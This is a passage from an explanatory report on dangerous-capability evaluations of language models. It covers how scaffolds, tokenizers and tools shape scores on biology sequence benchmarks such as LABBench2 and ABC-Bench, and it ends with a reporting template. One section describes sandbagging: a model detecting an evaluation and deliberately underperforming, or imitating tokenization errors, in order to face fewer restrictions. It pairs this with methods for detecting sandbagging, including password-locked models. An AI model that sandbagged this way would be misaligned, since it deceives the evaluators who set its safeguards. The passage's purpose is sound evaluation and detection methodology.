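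The question format seems to be part of the cause. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the calls that answered the questions received them in open-ended form. Gringras then compared the two formats on identical questions without splitting them. Open-ended questions raised the safety score by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 for sycophancy, but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 9.2. Some of these gaps may come from scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model marked the open-ended ones.

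The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in results, but its effect differed greatly between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. An average over models would not have shown either change. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration separately.

The main lesson for dangerous-capability evaluations is to check what input the model receives. A scaffold that drops a question's answer options removes information before the model can use it, much as a tokenizer removes direct access to letters. If a scaffold dropped part of an exact string, the system could fail at a step the model would have completed without the scaffold. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat a score from one elaborate scaffold as the upper limit of the model's ability.

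### Tokenization failure or sandbagging?

A model might also fail the string step on purpose. This is called sandbagging, and it is a concern in these evaluations because a low score can lead to fewer restrictions. The Code requires companies to minimise the risk of sandbagging, and its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming.

To help distinguish sandbagging from tokenization failures, evaluators can check whether errors depend on properties of the string, such as the length of its tokens, and whether they are equally common on harmless strings with the same properties. Both should be true of tokenization failures. Sandbagging should instead depend on the subject or on signs that the model is being evaluated.

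To run both checks, an evaluator can write short editing tasks that need no specialist knowledge, so a failure can't be due to ignorance of the subject. Half the tasks would have a harmless context and half a dangerous-sounding one, with the strings matched for length, token count and type of edit. The table gives invented accuracies for three possible results.

| Likely explanation | Harmless, short tokens | Harmless, long tokens | Dangerous, short tokens | Dangerous, long tokens |
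|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization failure | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Sandbagging or refusal | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 90% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Supplying the letters separately gives another clue. It should help with the long tokens if the tokenizer is to blame, whatever the subject.

The middle row of the table includes refusals because a model that has learned to avoid a subject will also fail only on that subject. Open refusals are easy to find in the transcript, and so are handovers like those from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 if the evaluator keeps the full log. Testing a version without safeguards removes many of these refusals and handovers. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning can probably remove them.

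The test can't rule out sandbagging completely. A model could imitate tokenization errors on dangerous items, or underperform on every item that looks like a test. METR suggests checking the whole evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure misses an ability the researchers know is there, they have little reason to trust a negative result on another model.

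### A reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for the four-step example, with more invented details.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Release without extra safeguards only if the system succeeds in less than 20% of attempts |
| User in the threat scenario | A skilled programmer with a laptop and one month |
| Model | Exact version, tested with and without its safeguards |
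| System | Scaffold version, system prompt, Python interpreter and web search |
| Budget | 1, 5 and 25 million tokens per attempt, with the score level after 5 million |
| Elicitation, and why it stopped | Six prompts, two scaffolds and light fine-tuning over 20 working days; the last three changes added less than one point each |
| Score with tools | 71% of 200 attempts (95% interval 64% to 77%) |
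| Score without tools | 4% of 200 attempts (95% interval 2% to 8%) |
| Score for each step, starting from correct earlier steps | 90% for each expert step; 5% for the string edit without tools and 98% with them |
| Who did the work | The model chose to use code and wrote the program itself in nearly every success |
| Failed attempts with tools | 55 failed at an expert step and 3 at the string edit; the evaluator fixed and reran attempts that crashed |
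| Checks for sandbagging | Errors rose with token length and were equally common on matched harmless strings |
| Reasons to test again | A new tool, a better scaffold or a large fall in the price of computation |
| Conclusion | The system is above the threshold and needs safeguards, although the model without tools is below it |

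## Biological sequence tasks with and without tools

Biologists write DNA with four letters (A, C, G and T) and proteins with twenty, one for each common amino acid. These sequences are often thousands of letters long, and one wrong letter can spoil an experiment. Developers use biological sequence tasks to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, so trouble with single characters can affect a safety decision.

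### Why BPE suits sequences badly

A BPE tokenizer merges pairs that are common in its training text. A general-purpose model's tokenizer is trained mostly on ordinary writing and code, where a run of capitals is usually an abbreviation or a heading. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* that such tokenizers often join several capitals into one token.

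These merges have nothing to do with biology. Cells read the DNA that codes for a protein three letters at a time, and each group of three, called a codon, stands for one amino acid or a stop signal. Suppose a toy tokenizer starts with the four letters and has learned the merges AC, AT, CAT and GAT, in that order.

| Sequence | How it relates to the first | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GATTACAT | – | GAT, T, AC, AT |
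| GATTGCAT | The fifth letter is G instead of A | GAT, T, G, CAT |
| ATGTAATC | The opposite strand of the DNA | AT, G, T, A, AT, C |

The first two codons are GAT and TAC. The tokenizer happens to keep GAT whole, but it splits TAC across two tokens. Changing the fifth letter also changes how the tokenizer splits the letters after it. The first two sequences both end in CAT, which is a single token in one and is split across two in the other.

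Biologists get the opposite strand by reversing the sequence and swapping A with T and C with G. The result has six tokens instead of four, and a model can't tell from the token IDs how the two strands are related. It has to recover each letter, swap it and write the letters backwards, and models have had trouble reversing even short strings.

Length makes this worse, as it did with the ciphers. A model that gets each letter right 99.9% of the time would write out 3,000 letters without a mistake only about 5% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it would have to average no more than one mistake in about 58,000 letters.

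### One letter per line

Jiang and colleagues found that putting each letter on its own line, instead of writing an unbroken sequence, more than tripled models' accuracy at aligning two sequences (lining up their matching letters). The line breaks keep the tokenizer from merging neighbouring letters, so one would expect this result if merged tokens were the obstacle.

But the line breaks, like other separators, also change the text. A ratio doesn't show how accurate the models became, since accuracy triples whether it rises from 5% to 15% or from 30% to 90%.

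Tokenization wasn't the main obstacle in every task. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 76.5% at naming the species group of a protein, and from 4.6% to 87.9% at naming the function of an RNA sequence. The examples gave the model no better access to the letters, so they probably helped by showing which labels the test expected.

Other low scores are near or below what random guessing would give. One task asks for an RNA sequence that folds into a given shape, and the score is the share of letters that match the original sequence. The six models scored between 13% and 27%, while guessing among four letters would score about 25%. On the protein version, they scored between 1% and 7%, while guessing among twenty letters would score about 5%. A different sequence might also fold into the right shape but match few letters of the original, so these scores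 aren't good evidence of a spelling problem.

Atom-counting errors in a small sample of molecules look more like the letter-counting errors. Jiang and colleagues print predicted atom counts for eight molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters. The carbon count was wrong for five molecules, the oxygen count for three and the nitrogen count for none. Carbon was by far the most common of the three elements, with 19 to 33 atoms per molecule, so errors were most frequent where the correct count was largest, as in CharBench.

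### Protein questions with and without the sequence

In *Lost in Tokenization*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked six models what a protein does, which metabolic pathway it belongs to and where in the cell it is found. The models received the protein's sequence, a text description of the protein, or both. Standard bioinformatics programs produced the description by looking for known segments in the sequence and for similar proteins that scientists have already studied. Another language model scored the answers out of 100.

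| Model | Sequence only | Sequence and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 43.3 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Evolla | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| NatureLM | 6.8 | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 | 39.8 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

The description helped every model a great deal. Adding the raw sequence to it made four models do worse, by 0.2 to 3.5 points, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 did slightly better. These results don't support Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that adding the sequence consistently makes the answers worse.

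Despite the title, the experiment doesn't test whether models can access single characters. None of the questions are about particular letters, and a biologist who can see every letter would normally run the same programs to find out what a protein does. Zhuang and colleagues blame the opposite problem, arguing that tokens holding a single amino acid are too small because they break up the longer patterns that carry biological meaning. Testing either explanation would require giving a model the same sequence in different tokens, which they didn't do.

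Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than doubled once other programs had analysed the sequence, which shows how much a system can add to a model's performance. However, the model did not choose or run those programs.

### LABBench2: in the prompt, in a file or not supplied

The best-known tests of practical biology skills began with LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. It included 41 multiple-choice questions about molecular cloning, which is cutting and joining DNA to make a new construct. FutureHouse expected each question to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and suggested that doing well on them might be necessary and sufficient for an AI system to be a valuable assistant in biology. Models have since exceeded the human score on these questions.

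*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor, made the tasks harder and more realistic. It has more than 1,900 tasks, including 400 questions about sequences (SeqQA2) and 14 cloning projects that a model has to design from start to finish (CloningQA). Programs check the sequence and cloning answers. Many of these tasks come in three versions, which give the model the sequence in different ways and make quite different demands on it. Models attempt them with and without tools.

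| Where the sequence is | Without tools | With a code interpreter and web search |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The model works from the tokens | The model has to copy the sequence into its program |
| In a file | The model works from the tokens | The program can open the file, so the model need not copy anything |
| Not supplied | The model has to remember the sequence | The model has to find the right database record |

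Tools substantially raised scores on both sequence and cloning tasks, and Laurent and colleagues call them a "great equalizer" because they narrowed the gaps between models' scores. On the sequence questions, supplying the sequence in a file worked almost as well as putting it in the prompt. GPT-5.2 Pro was an exception, but only because its interface didn't accept the required file types.

When they had tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better on the cloning tasks if the sequences were in files rather than in the prompt. Laurent and colleagues point to the length of the inputs, often 3,000 letters or more. A likely reason length matters is that a model has to copy a sequence from the prompt to use it in a program, whereas a program that opens a file gets the exact string. There were only 14 tasks, so the difference could come from one or two of them.

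Every model did very poorly when it had to retrieve the sequence, even with tools. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, a page in a public collection of evaluations, compares some of GPT-5.2's published scores with a June 2026 re-run. With neither the sequence nor any tools, GPT-5.2 answered 9.5% of the sequence questions correctly in the original run and 11.5% in the re-run. Tokenization can't be the main reason for these low scores, because the model had no sequence to misread. With tools, the bottleneck is finding the right record in a specialised database. Models also do this badly in the parts of LABBench2 that test database access directly.

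### What the narrowing gap shows about each model

If two models score differently without tools but about the same with them, the weaker one evidently had enough knowledge to use them for the right operation. Its lower score without tools mostly reflected trouble carrying out that operation, whether in reading the letters, counting or calculating. The gap in SeqQA2 scores without tools therefore seems to overstate the difference in the models' knowledge of molecular biology.

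This holds only for the kinds of question in the test. SeqQA2 consists of 20 question templates with 20 variants each, so a model that always fails one template loses five percentage points. Without a fixed-script baseline or tool-call logs, it is also unclear how much of the method each model worked out and how much came from ready-made library functions.

Tools help some models less than others. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) compares four models on SeqQA2, first alone and then in a scaffold that breaks each question into steps and runs them as code. One strong model gained only 10.25 percentage points (41 of 400 questions) because it could already answer many questions directly. Some results stayed below 80% even with the scaffold.

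Tools also don't make models perform alike in biology generally. The leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* page gives average scores across all the tests, most of which don't involve sequences.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 17.0 |
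| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 14.6 |

With tools, the gap between the best and worst model grew from 8 points to 14, and GPT-5.2 rose from fourth place to first. A code interpreter runs much the same computation for every model on a sequence question, but the quality of a literature search depends more on the model. The gains don't measure the effect of tools alone, because the runs with tools also used high reasoning effort and most of the averages without tools include one more test. All five models are now at least a generation old.

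### Which subtasks look like tokenization failures

Laurent and colleagues also break down SeqQA2 results by question type, with the sequence in the prompt. Results vary between types, and tokenization is a plausible cause of only part of that variation.

| Subtask | Result | Is tokenization a likely cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying amino acids in a longer sequence | Among the lowest scores for all models | Yes, it resembles finding a letter's position in a word |
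| Designing primers (short pieces of DNA that match part of a longer one) | Among the lowest scores for all models | Partly, but the model also has to follow design rules |
| GC content (the share of letters that are G or C) | Tools help especially | Partly, but counting and division are also involved |
| Enzyme kinetics (how fast a reaction runs) | Tools help especially | No, the difficulty is mainly calculation |
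| Judging a sequence's complexity or scoring an alignment | Higher scores for all models | Little sign of it |

Enzyme kinetics is a useful control because tools help with it even though the calculation doesn't depend on reading a long string. A gain from tools therefore doesn't by itself show that the tokenizer caused the failure. Alignment scoring also complicates the tokenizer explanation, because the models did fairly well on it even though it depends on letters. They may have had enough room to reason, or the sequences may have been easy to compare.

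To distinguish these causes, an evaluator could ask the same questions without tools in two formats, one with the sequence unbroken and one with each letter on its own line. Separating the letters should improve amino-acid identification much more than enzyme kinetics. The score on GC-content questions with separated letters would show how much of the difficulty remains.

Low scores can also come from refusals. GPT-5.2 with tools completed 4 of the 14 cloning tasks (28.6%), but it declined about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds, according to Inspect Evals. It therefore completed about half of the eight or nine it attempted.

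### ABC-Bench: a test given only with tools

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents, with tools in every run. In one task, the agent designs short DNA fragments that can be joined into a given sequence. In another, it writes a script for a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid. The researchers ran each model ten times per task and compared the scores, from 0 to 1, with those of human experts. The experts had up to five hours per task and no help from AI.

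| | Fragment design | Robot script |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tools | Python and a command line | The same, plus web search and a robot simulator |
| Average expert score | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.20 (9 people) |
| Best model score | 1.00 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

All eight models beat the median expert on both tasks. Some of the experts' errors were mistakes in their code, so the comparison partly measures programming skill. Opus had a perfect score on fragment design, but it refused more than half of the attempts. Liu and colleagues corrected the scores for refusals and marked this one as low-confidence.

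A run without tools would have shown something different for each task. Designing fragments requires reproducing exact stretches of a long sequence, so a model that knows the rules perfectly could still fail by getting one letter wrong. If it scored low without Python and perfectly with it, that would suggest that exact string handling was the weak point. The robot task would reveal less about character handling because its answer is a program. Removing the tools from that task would mainly show how much an agent depends on looking up documentation and testing its script.

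A third condition would be more informative than either extreme: the model writes a program but cannot run it, and the evaluator runs it once. Success would show that the model knew the method without help from error messages.

As in the four-step example, these runs would help explain the score but shouldn't change a decision about safeguards.

A laboratory test shows why the whole system matters more for risk. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote robot scripts for a standard, harmless DNA assembly, and a person ran them and passed any error messages back to the model. The model consistently corrected an error after seeing the message once, and all three experiments produced the right DNA. Its success rate was higher than in the simulated test, where it had the simulator but, Liu and colleagues suspect, didn't always use it to check its work thoroughly. In the laboratory, the person supplied the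 check that the model may have skipped, and a user with no programming expertise could do the same.

### How developers use these tests

Developers' documents draw on both families of tests. Liu and colleagues list 2025 model cards from Anthropic and OpenAI that include ABC-Bench tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), for a life-science model, lists an open-ended version of ProtocolQA among its evaluations of biological and chemical risk. ProtocolQA is the part of LAB-Bench that asks what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Its questions are mostly ordinary prose, so a tokenization gap should affect them much less than it affects sequence tasks.

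OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that the model beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 LABBench2 tasks, with the most notable improvement on CloningQA. Each of the 14 cloning tasks is worth about seven points, so even a large improvement may come from a few tasks.

A sequence score is hard to use without its test conditions. One version of the public leaderboard, on Edison Scientific's page, lists Claude Opus 4.6 first on SeqQA2 with 44.2%. Another, on its *LabBench2* page, lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 52.5%. Neither summary specifies the tool setting or whether the leading model received the sequence in the prompt, opened it from a file or had to find it. These conditions can affect the score more than the choice of model does.
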